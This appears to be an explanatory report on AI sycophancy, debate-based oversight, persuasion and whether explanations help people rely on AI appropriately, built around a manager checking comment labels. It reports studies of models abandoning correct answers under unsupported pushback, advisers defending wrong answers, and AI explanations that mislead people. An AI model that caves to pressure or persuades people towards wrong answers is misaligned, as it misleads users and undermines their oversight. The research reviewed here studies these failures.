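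Dropping a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful is a form of sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define sycophancy as a model seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and they trace it partly to training. Developers commonly ask people which of two replies they prefer, then train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. In an analysis of 15,000 such pairs, people tended to prefer the reply that matched the user's views, other things being equal. They also tended to prefer truthful replies, so this kind of training can encourage both sycophancy and truthfulness.

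To test for sycophancy, researchers ask a model a question with a known answer, then send a message that expresses doubt but contains no evidence. They record the model's answer before and after that message. They need to count changes from wrong to right as well as from right to wrong, because otherwise a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score even though it would be impossible to correct.

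Sharma and colleagues sent five assistants the same message the manager typed above. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues challenged ten models on seven classification tasks, which resemble the manager's labelling. On average, the models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points.

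Yet every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. GPT-4, for example, changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. Accuracy still fell because most first answers were right, so there were more of them to lose, and because a model could replace one wrong answer with another. The wording of the challenge also made a large difference. About 24% of answers changed after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 57% after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

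### What newer models do

Models change some answers even without a challenge, so Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared each challenged conversation with an otherwise identical one that left out the user's challenge. They made about 760,000 of these comparisons with eleven commercial models.

A model that rarely reverses its answer under one kind of challenge may do so more often under another. On 240 short moral scenarios, GPT-5 mini was 38 percentage points more likely to reverse its verdict after the user stated a fairly confident opposing opinion, but only 5 points more likely after a mild challenge that stated no opinion. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 13 points more likely to reverse after the opposing opinion and 22 points more likely after the mild challenge. Claude Opus 5 showed no increase after either.

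Both kinds of pressure had effects 37 to 40 points larger on scenarios where a model's own verdict varied from run to run than on those where it never varied. Comment 212, which received "satisfied" in 41 of the 50 invented runs described earlier, would only just fall into the uncertain group.

Huang and Zhang also gave six of the models arithmetic problems, where they could tell whether a changed answer was a correction or a mistake. When the user stated an opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers 51 percentage points more often than right ones, and it often redid the calculation in its reply. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, usually without showing new working.

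The length allowed for a model's reply also affects how it responds to a challenge. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave small open models exam questions and then challenged their answers. When one of them, Qwen3-4B, had to respond within 96 tokens (words or pieces of words), it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With up to 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. After the challenge, its accuracy rose by 5.7 points with the longer limit and fell slightly with the shorter one.

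Other recent results are less encouraging. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models abandoned just over 40% of their right answers under pressure and corrected only about 13% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without evidence made models drop correct answers but did not lead them to correct wrong ones. That paper covers short factual answers, and reconsidering may not help a model that never knew the fact. Labelling comment 212 is more like answering an exam question, because everything the model needs is in the text.

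### What a changed label is worth

Suppose 90% of the manager's 400 labels are right, and each comment can only be labelled "satisfied" or "dissatisfied". The manager asks "Are you sure?" about every label. At Lee's rates for Qwen3-4B with long replies, the model would change 13.6% of the right labels and 43.2% of the wrong ones.

| | First label right | First label wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
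| Model changes the label | 49 | 17 | 66 |
| Model keeps the label | 311 | 23 | 334 |
| Total | 360 | 40 | 400 |

Only 17 of the 66 changed labels, or 26%, were wrong to begin with. The model is three times as likely to change a wrong label as a right one, but there are nine times as many right ones. In general, Bayes' theorem gives

P(wrong | changed) = (1 − *a*)*c* / [(1 − *a*)*c* + *ak*]

where *a* is the share of first labels that are right, *c* is the chance that the model changes a wrong label, and *k* is the chance that it changes a right one.

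Challenging every label would also reduce the number of right labels from 360 to 328. Lee shows that a challenge improves accuracy only if the initial accuracy *a* is below *c*/(*c* + *k*), where *c* is the share of wrong labels that the AI corrects when challenged and *k* is the share of right labels that it makes wrong. At these rates, the threshold is 76%. If the AI keeps a label after a challenge, that is only weak evidence that the label is right, because the chance of an error falls only from 10% to about 7%.

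The manager usually has a reason for challenging a particular label, so they already suspect it is wrong. If they were 80% sure that comment 212's label was wrong, they would be about 93% sure after the model changed it, but most of that confidence would come from having read the comment. If the model abandons right answers more often than wrong ones, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in arithmetic, a change would be slight evidence that the first answer was right.

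### Questioning an adviser who may be wrong

The opposite failure, a persuasive defence of a wrong answer, is harder to count because whether a defence persuades depends on the listener. Researchers study it with a setup called consultancy, in which a judge questions one adviser and then chooses between two answers. The adviser knows more about the subject than the judge and argues for the wrong answer half the time. Researchers compare consultancy with debate, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers.

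*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The advisers, most of them experienced student debaters, could read the whole story, while the judges saw only the advisers' arguments and the short quotations they chose. Judges answered correctly 74% of the time after questioning one adviser and 84% after a debate. When the single adviser defended the wrong answer, judges accepted it 40% of the time.

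Judges sometimes got the decisive passage from a single adviser by questioning carefully. But in 52% of their mistakes with a single adviser, they had failed to get the key evidence, which the adviser had a strong incentive to withhold. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence, and judges needed an average of 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 with a single adviser. Judges lost this benefit if they stopped too soon, and in a quarter of the debates they got wrong, they had decided after one round.

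When GPT-4 played the advisers, debate made no clear difference. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancy, where they questioned a single adviser. GPT-4 defended wrong answers so badly that judges were right more often when it argued for a wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues expected consultancy to work less well as advisers became more skilled.

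Later studies mostly favour debate over a single adviser. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate. Human judges reached 88% accuracy and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% for naive baselines. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges find the truth. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, used AI judges and let the advisers choose which answer to defend, which is closer to ordinary use. Debates convinced the judges of wrong answers less often than a single adviser did. On some tasks, though, debate did little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

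In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate. With a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%, and talking to the adviser tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge. The comparison is too pessimistic for comment 212, because the manager can read the whole comment and the model is probably right more than half the time. It fits the summary of all 400 comments better, because if the model defends "staff are broadly content" with five well-chosen quotations, the manager hasn't seen most of the comments it left out.

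### Why a wrong defence can convince

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more a wrong AI verdict changes people's beliefs when it comes with a false explanation. 589 people rated news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then revise their ratings. Wrong verdicts alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a false explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

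In a 2024 preprint by Danry and colleagues, false AI explanations changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did. That may be partly because honest explanations often agreed with what people already thought, leaving less to change. People were less likely to believe a false headline when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. But considering themselves knowledgeable about a headline did not protect them from being misled. The participants couldn't ask follow-up questions, and the explanations came from GPT-3, an early model.

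Current models are much more persuasive, especially in conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy. The AI systems shifted people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped choose the topics and prepared in advance. In a separate experiment, where participants could donate from a £1 bonus, conversations with an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for conversations with professional fundraisers.

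The AI's advantage seems to come from giving more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to replying at human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making inaccurate claims.

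The researchers had instructed these systems to persuade, which the manager has not done. The effect on opinions also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 within ten months. But the manager will decide about comment 212 within minutes, before any such effect could fade, and a long reply could be convincing just because it gives six reasons for "satisfied". If the manager asked for the single strongest piece of evidence, there would at least be only one claim to check.

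### Better questions than "are you sure?"

Telling a model not to change its answer without a reason may not help. In Lee's tests with short replies, that instruction had no measurable effect on Qwen3-4B. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) raises a different risk, that training models to resist pressure can make them worse at revising their answers when they should. It distinguishes between abandoning a correct answer without new information and correcting a wrong one after seeing relevant evidence. Users want models to do the first less often but still do the second.

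The manager can therefore quote "if you never see your children" and ask how the label fits it, instead of just expressing doubt. The manager could also object in the same tone to a label that is plainly right, to test whether the model is responding to the quotation or just to the objection. If the model changes that label too, its revised answer on comment 212 is little evidence that the original label was wrong.

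Neutral wording should also help. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) tested eleven challenges and found that models agreed with the user more when the challenge was more aggressive. Huang and Zhang found that pressure on yes-or-no questions often pushed models towards "no", whether they were asked if an action was wrong or if it was acceptable. Asking "Which theme fits comment 212 best?" avoids this, and Lee's results suggest letting the model work through the comment before it answers.

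It is often better to ask again in a new session that includes the comment and the themes but not the first label. In one experiment, Huang and Zhang took verdicts that models gave only occasionally, put them in the conversation as the models' earlier answers, and asked again without pressure. The models switched to their usual verdict 53% as often as they would have if they had ignored the earlier answer. When the earlier verdict came with an explanation, the figure fell to between 37% and 40%.

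An explanation can also make a model less likely to correct an error when the user challenges it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less likely to abandon a wrong answer when it saw a calculation with one wrong step, presented as its own earlier work, than when it saw only the wrong result. This did not hold for every model and type of challenge, but a manager who asks "why?" before questioning the label may make the model less likely to change it.

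These experiments did not test whether people find more errors by using fresh sessions. A new session would repeat any mistake that comes from the instructions, such as choosing themes early in the list too often, so the manager should reorder the themes in some sessions. If the answers then differ, the manager should read the comment rather than accept the most common answer.

The manager can also ask what evidence would change the label. None of the experiments above tested this question, but a specific answer gives the manager something to check. If the answer is that the label would be "dissatisfied" had the writer mentioned harm to their personal life, the manager can point out that never seeing one's children is such a harm. If the answer is that removing "fine" would change the label, the manager can test that edit with repeated runs. If the model can't name anything that would change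 the label, the manager has no way to test its defence.

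## Whether explanations improve understanding

After questioning the model about comment 212, the manager may feel that they know how it labels comments. But they may have read more into the model's answers than the answers contained, or they may have understood every answer and still be unable to predict how the model would label the next comment. An explanation can make people feel that they understand a model without improving their ability to interpret its answers or predict its behavior, so researchers need to measure all three.

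### What researchers measure

The feeling of understanding is the easiest to measure, because researchers can ask people about it. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), for example, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can understand why the system provided specific explanations."

Researchers test whether people understood an explanation by asking what it shows, and they include some questions that can't be answered from it. Suppose a feature attribution shows that "fine" pushed comment 212 towards "satisfied with scheduling". The manager can tell from this whether "fine" counted for or against the label, but not whether it is the most important word across all 400 comments. If they answer that it is, they have misread the explanation.

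Understanding the system itself means being able to predict its outputs or say where it goes wrong. In a prediction test, someone who assumes that the system will repeat its previous answer may often be right without understanding it, so Hong and Roth measured how often their AI judges made this assumption.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People often believe they understand how something works, such as a toilet, better than they do. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth, and Rozenblit and Keil first demonstrated it in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they asked people to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as zips and can openers, and then write step-by-step explanations of four of them. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital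 cities, film plots or how to cook pasta.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of whether AI explanations produce the same illusion. Participants played lenders reviewing loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Coloured cells used Shapley values to show how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the estimate. A moderator supervised 40 participants, and another 107 took part online on their own. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

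| Stage | Online group | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's estimates only | 4.33 | Skipped this stage |
| Explored the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Wrote down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Predicted the model's estimates | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Saw how well they had predicted | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but after seeing their test results, they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. The online group answered an average of 2.66 of the eight prediction questions correctly and the supervised group answered 2.85, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

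A poor test result would lower most people's opinion of their understanding, so the last drop is weak evidence for the illusion. The supervised group's drop after writing is stronger evidence, because nobody had yet told them how they were doing. The online group's rating hardly moved after writing, perhaps because they wrote for about seven minutes, compared with the supervised group's eleven. Chromik and colleagues had no group take the prediction test without explanations, so the study could not measure how much the explanations taught people.

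Six of the supervised participants thought aloud as they worked, and they tended to build general rules from a few cases. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed the effect of another feature. The manager could also generalize too quickly after reading the model's explanations of three or four labels.

Being able to ask an AI may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they already know whatever they can easily look up or ask an AI about.

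### Feeling more understanding and more trust

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) measured how well people felt they understood an AI model and how much they trusted its predictions. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write explanations of charts that show how AI models make predictions, such as a heat map of suspected defects on a circuit board. Each of 128 people rated seven charts with and without the text. With the text, their average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 out of 5, and their trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

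The researchers then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the rise in trust went along with the rise in perceived understanding. It splits the total effect on trust into two parts:

*c* = *c*′ + *ab*

Here *c* is the total effect of the text on trust (0.255 points), *a* is its effect on perceived understanding (0.351), and *b* is how much trust rose for each point of perceived understanding (0.682). The product *ab* is 0.239, which leaves only 0.016 for *c*′, the part of the effect that perceived understanding does not account for.

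The researchers controlled only whether people saw the text, not how well they felt they understood the model, so the results don't show that the text increased trust by making people feel they understood. The ratings could look similar if some people trusted the model first and then felt that they understood it, or if a confident, well-organised text raised both ratings directly. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not by itself establish a cause, and that an illusion of understanding would also fit their results.

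The circuit-board explanation could have raised trust in another way, because it ended by reporting that heat maps had increased inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust the system, but it does not explain how the system works. Of the seven charts, the circuit board also had the largest gain in perceived understanding.

A better test would vary understanding separately. Researchers could give one group a text that explains the chart and another an equally polished text that does not, then use factual questions to check that the first group learned more.

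### Inventing what an explanation leaves out

Xuan and colleagues studied whether people understand the explanations themselves. They interviewed nine people with no formal training in machine learning about Alex, who had applied for a higher credit limit and received a score of 31 from a model. The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time: a feature attribution, a counterfactual listing changes that would raise Alex's score, and an individual conditional expectation (ICE) explanation. The ICE explanation was a set of curves, each showing how the score would change if one fact about Alex changed and the others stayed the same.

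For each explanation, the interviewees had to say which features affected Alex's score most, whether a particular feature helped or hurt, what would happen if that feature increased, and what Alex could do to reach a score of 50. No single explanation contained enough information to answer all four questions.

People usually understood what an explanation showed. When it did not contain the answer, they seldom noticed and made assumptions to produce one. All nine people used the ICE curves to rank the features, for instance by picking the steepest. But the steepness of a curve shows how much changing the feature would change the score, not how much the feature's current value contributed to the current score of 31. Seven people also assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important causes of that score.

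The manager could easily make the second mistake. After reading the model's correct explanation that replacing "fine" with "bearable" would change comment 212's label, the manager might conclude that "fine" mattered most, even though changing "I suppose" might also have changed the label.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because people can't tell what they can conclude from them without knowing how they were made, and the explanations hide those details. Showing the interviewees all three explanations together on a dashboard that contained every answer did not reliably help. They often kept using their favourite, and one took the agreement between two explanations as confirmation that a misreading was correct.

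The interviewees then used an ordinary conversational explainer, which picked a suitable explanation for each question. One interviewee read about feature attributions but still insisted on using the ICE curves to find the most important features. The explainer had given the right information without mentioning that the interviewee's earlier interpretation was wrong. This shows how a correct answer can leave a misunderstanding in place, though nine interviews are too few to establish how common that is.

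### Correcting the misreading

The researchers designed the Explanation Navigator, the credit-limit explainer described earlier, to correct such mistakes. It first identifies what the user wants to know, then checks its notes on whether the current explanation can show it. If so, the system answers directly. If not, it tells the user why and then shows an explanation that can. For example, if someone looking at ICE curves asks which feature matters most, the system explains why the curves cannot show this, then shows a feature attribution.

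Xuan and colleagues tested this online with 316 people, each of whom saw either feature attributions or ICE curves. Some received only the explanation and a short note about what it showed. Others could also question a version of the Navigator that stopped after the third step, and the rest used the full Navigator. Everyone with a chatbot had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants.

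The researchers then took the chatbot away and asked everyone ten questions about two new applicants. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Explanation and questions | Explanation only | First three steps | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution, all ten | 49.3% | 61.5% | 76.0% |
| Feature attribution, the six it could not answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
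| ICE, all ten | 40.1% | 49.2% | 72.0% |
| ICE, the six it could not answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. People using the Navigator had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" every time, because they also did about 13 percentage points better on the four questions that the explanation could answer. (For feature attribution, the separate results for the two kinds of question imply overall scores of about 44% and 72%, rather than 49.3% and 76.0%, but the gain is about 27 points either way.)

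Some of the gain over the explanation alone may come from extra practice, since people with the full Navigator took an average of 16 minutes to finish the study, compared with 10 for those without a chatbot. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer because both groups took about the same time. It suggests that people learn an explanation's limits better if they also see where to find the missing answer. Only the nine interviews suggest that the Navigator would do better than an ordinary conversational explainer, because the study did not include one.

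People who used the Navigator scored much higher but did not rate the explanations as significantly easier to understand. A study that relied on that rating would have missed most of the benefit. Even with the full system, people gave unsupported answers to more than a third of the questions that the explanation could not answer.

### Beating a model without understanding it

Someone can understand an explanation's limits and still not know where the model fails. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, a pilot study with 42 people. They trained a model to predict hourly bike rentals and deliberately gave it too little data. Some of its errors were easy to spot, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

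Everyone saw the model's predictions and graphs of how features such as temperature and wind affected them. One group could also question a chatbot about the graphs, while the other had a fixed page of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then made new predictions without the chatbot, the page or any feedback.

On average, participants' predictions were off by 99.31 rentals, compared with 120.56 for the model. The group with the chatbot, whose average error was 100.73, did no better than the group with the fixed page, whose average error was 97.87.

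Participants then answered eight multiple-choice questions about how the model worked and eight about where it made large errors. They answered about 48% of the first set and 33% of the second correctly, compared with 20% and 17% expected from guessing. The two groups' scores differed by only about three percentage points on each set.

People had therefore learned something about the model, but they could improve on its predictions without being able to say where it failed. They might have known from experience that few people cycle in a gale, or learned from the practice cases to adjust certain predictions. Kruschel and colleagues say their study design cannot distinguish these possibilities from real understanding of the model. Similarly, the manager might correct comment 212 by reading it, without learning that the list of themes caused the error.

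Conversation may still be useful despite this result. Participants made only modest use of the help available, and the graphs may already have been clear enough. The researchers don't expect a larger sample to change the result much, but that seems too confident. From their figures, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average error runs from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to 15 in the fixed page's favour. An advantage of 10 rentals would be nearly half of people's improvement over the model.

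### Finding answers while the tool is available

The most favourable results for conversation come from Slack and colleagues' study of TalkToModel, which turns typed questions into calculations on a model. Healthcare workers answered questions about a diabetes model more accurately with TalkToModel than with a dashboard, and in about half the time.

Those accuracy figures exclude questions that people marked "could not determine". The healthcare workers did this for about 14% of questions with TalkToModel and 25% with the dashboard. If those responses count as incorrect, the workers answered about 79% of all questions correctly with TalkToModel and 49% with the dashboard, which slightly increases TalkToModel's advantage. Thirteen people with graduate-level training in machine learning also did better with TalkToModel, correctly answering every question they completed, compared with 62.5%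 with the dashboard.

Much of the difference came from how hard it was to find information in the dashboard. Two questions about the most important features for a single patient accounted for 47% of the healthcare workers' mistakes on the dashboard. To answer them, people had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the features, whereas with TalkToModel they could just ask.

Participants had TalkToModel open while they answered. Xuan et al. and Kruschel et al. took their chatbots away before the test, which made it harder and a better measure of what people had learned. But a manager working through 400 comments can keep a side thread open, and may not need to remember how the model treats "fine" if a quick calculation will show it.

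## Trust and appropriate reliance

A side thread that answers every question sensibly will probably make the manager trust the model more. The added trust helps only if the manager then keeps the correct labels and changes the wrong ones.

Suppose 360 of the 400 labels are right, and the only choices are "satisfied" and "dissatisfied". A manager who trusts the model completely keeps all 40 errors. A wary manager who changes 60 labels does better only if more than 30 of the 60 were wrong, because changing a right label adds an error. If the manager picked the 60 at random, about 54 would have been right, and the results would contain about 88 errors.

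People's reports of how much they rely on an AI system only weakly predict how often they follow its recommendations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying on the AI more did follow its recommendations more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation. People who based their decisions on the AI's explanations reported relying on it more, while those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. Reading the evidence may make people more independent, or people who are already more independent may be more likely to read it.

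### Switching when wrong, holding firm when right

To find out whether advice helped someone, researchers need to know what that person would have decided without it. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022) proposed two measures for experiments in which people answer a question, see the AI's advice and then give a final answer. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers the cases where the advice could rescue someone from a mistake:

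RAIR = (times the person switched to the right answer) / (times the first answer was wrong and the advice was right)

Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers the cases where the advice could lead someone into a mistake:

RSR = (times the person kept the right answer) / (times the first answer was right and the advice was wrong)

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The table applies them to two invented managers who each label 20 comments as "satisfied" or "dissatisfied" before seeing the model's label. Their first answers are identical, but one is cautious about changing them and the other always adopts the model's label.

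| First answer | Model's label | Comments | Cautious manager's final answer right | Trusting manager's final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong | Right | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 20 | 14 | 14 |

The cautious manager has a RAIR of 0.50 (3/6) and an RSR of 0.75 (3/4). The trusting manager has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Both finish with 14 right answers, so a study that measured only accuracy would not show the difference between them.

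The measures leave out the ten comments on which the manager's first answer and the model's label agreed, because nobody can tell whether the manager relied on the model there. A simpler and more common measure, the share of right advice that people accept, includes them. The cautious manager would score 11 out of 14, or 79%, on that measure, although in eight of those cases the manager had already answered correctly.

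For these 20 comments, the number of right final answers is

8 + 6 × RAIR + 4 × RSR

A manager who switched to the model's answer on five of the six comments in the second row and kept their own on three of the four in the third would get 16 right, or 80%. That beats both the manager's first answers (60%) and the model (70%). Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the person with advice outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. The cautious and trusting managers only match the model, so neither meets this definition.

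RAIR and RSR are hard to use outside experiments. The manager normally sees the label on comment 212 before forming an opinion, so there is no first answer to compare with the final one. Asking for a first answer might make people more careful than usual.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) raises a deeper objection, that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time and the manager cannot tell which labels are wrong. The best policy is then to accept every label, yet doing so gives an RSR of 0, and every accepted error counts as overreliance. The framework instead compares people with a rational decision-maker facing the same task. It measures separately how much people lose by following advice too often or too seldom and how much they lose by failing to distinguish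 good advice from bad. Telling the manager how accurate the model is might solve the first problem, but the second requires better evidence about individual labels.

### Early experiments disagreed

In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues asked whether explanations help a person and an AI perform better together than either would alone. According to a summary by Schemmer and colleagues, explanations that pointed out the most important features made reliance less appropriate, while those that adapted to the AI's confidence made it more appropriate.

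The same summary covers four other studies of explanations that showed which features were important to an individual prediction. Two found that the explanations improved reliance, one found that they harmed it and one found no effect. Part of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. The study that found harm counted only how often people accepted wrong advice, so it could not have detected any benefit when the advice was right.

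Schemmer and colleagues used their two measures in an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. The 199 usable participants each judged 16 reviews, and for each review they saw a classifier's prediction and could then change their answer. Half of them also saw the words that had most influenced the prediction, highlighted using LIME. RAIR was higher with highlighting than without it (0.39 versus 0.30), while RSR was slightly lower (0.69 versus 0.72), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average trust was almost the same in both groups, at 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without it, so a trust questionnaire would not have revealed the effect.

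Schemmer and colleagues conclude that people had not simply followed the classifier more often, since that would have reduced RSR significantly. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR, calculated from their figures, runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5. A loss as large as the gain in RAIR therefore remains possible. Final accuracy with highlighting was 56.3%, slightly above the 53.9% for participants' first answers and the classifier's 50% on these reviews. The classifier was normally 86% accurate, but the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was wrong half the time, which made it much easier to beat.

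Other kinds of explanation can improve one measure while worsening the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations based only on features, but a lower RSR than conditions without examples.

A more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a small benefit and no clear harm from written explanations of AI advice that drew on several kinds of data. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when people saw one combined recommendation and by 3.8 points when they saw the advice broken down. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. According to the paper, these gains don't show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong, because explanations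 had a similar effect on acceptance of both. If most of a system's advice is right, anything that makes people accept more of it will raise average appropriate reliance.

### Five ways to explain a loan decision

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, by He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, tested whether it helps to ask the system questions, which the experiments above did not. The study used 306 people and ten loan applications. Participants first decided alone whether each applicant was creditworthy, then saw the prediction of an AI that was right 70% of the time and made a final decision.

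One group saw only the prediction. A second had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for trying out changes to the application. A third got the same explanations in a conversation, by choosing questions from menus. A fourth had a version of that conversation that steered them towards the facts they had named as most important to their own decision. The fifth could type any question to an agent built on GPT-4, which ran the explanation tools and put the results into words.

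| Help with the prediction | Final answer matched the AI | RAIR | RSR | Final accuracy | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 86% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% | 34 |
| Menu-driven conversation | 89% | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% | 52 |
| Steered conversation | 85% | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% | 45 |
| Language-model agent | 89% | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% | 62 |

Without explanations, people who were right kept their answer more than half the time when the AI gave wrong advice, compared with about one time in nine with the agent. RSR was significantly lower in every group with explanations than in the group without, and significantly lower with the agent than with the dashboard. These figures are averages of rough individual scores. The AI was wrong on only three of the ten loans, so each person's RSR depends on at most three decisions.

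The evidence of a benefit is weaker. Only the menu-driven conversation gave a significantly higher RAIR than no explanation, and the overall test for RAIR did not meet the stricter of the two significance thresholds that He and colleagues marked. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, and every group scored below the 70% that participants would have got by accepting every prediction.

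The average accuracy and agreement figures also show how well each group told right predictions from wrong ones. A final decision is right if it matches a right prediction or differs from a wrong one, so the two figures together imply how often people agreed with each kind. Without explanations, people agreed with about 76% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones. With the menu-driven conversation, they agreed with about 90% of right predictions and 87% of wrong ones. With the agent, they agreed with wrong predictions slightly more often than right ones, at about 93% compared with 87%.

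Lack of time does not explain this, since the agent group took nearly three times as long as the group without explanations, partly because participants had to look at two or more kinds of explanation for each loan. The agent group also did worst on the study's objective test of understanding, which compared the three facts people considered most important with the facts that had most influenced the AI.

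He et al. suspect that the agent's fluent replies strengthened the illusion of explanatory depth and made the AI more persuasive. Even a faithful explanation could have this effect, because it can sound like a reason to accept a wrong prediction.

The agent result needs repeating before anyone relies on the exact figures. The researchers registered their hypotheses and planned comparisons before collecting data, but they added the agent outside that plan, as a follow-up. The agent also used GPT-4, and a newer model might describe the explanations differently.

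The paper's abstract is more favourable to conversation than its results are. The abstract reports that users understood the AI better with the conversational interface than with the dashboard. However, the statistical tests found no significant improvement, and He and colleagues state in the body of the paper that the results did not support their hypothesis about understanding. Trust did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the conversations either. The agent group tended to score lower on the trust questionnaires than the other groups with explanations, although it was the worst at resisting wrong advice.

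Asking follow-up questions does not necessarily stop people from accepting a chatbot's false claims. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's replies and recorded how 77 people used it for quizzes, an article summary and travel planning. People whose final work contained more of the misinformation tended to paste in whole sections and not read the task carefully. Some hesitated over a false reply and asked about it, then accepted it anyway. These are correlations, so asking questions may not have made people more likely to accept the misinformation.

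### Explanations, links and contradictions

Chatbots usually follow an answer with supporting details, without running any explanation tool. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. Many took its supporting details as a somewhat faithful account of how it had reached the answer, but three who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected that idea.

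Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Before answering each question, they saw a prepared reply from an AI called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some replies contained only the answer, while others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often people's final answers agreed with Theta's.

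| Theta's reply | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

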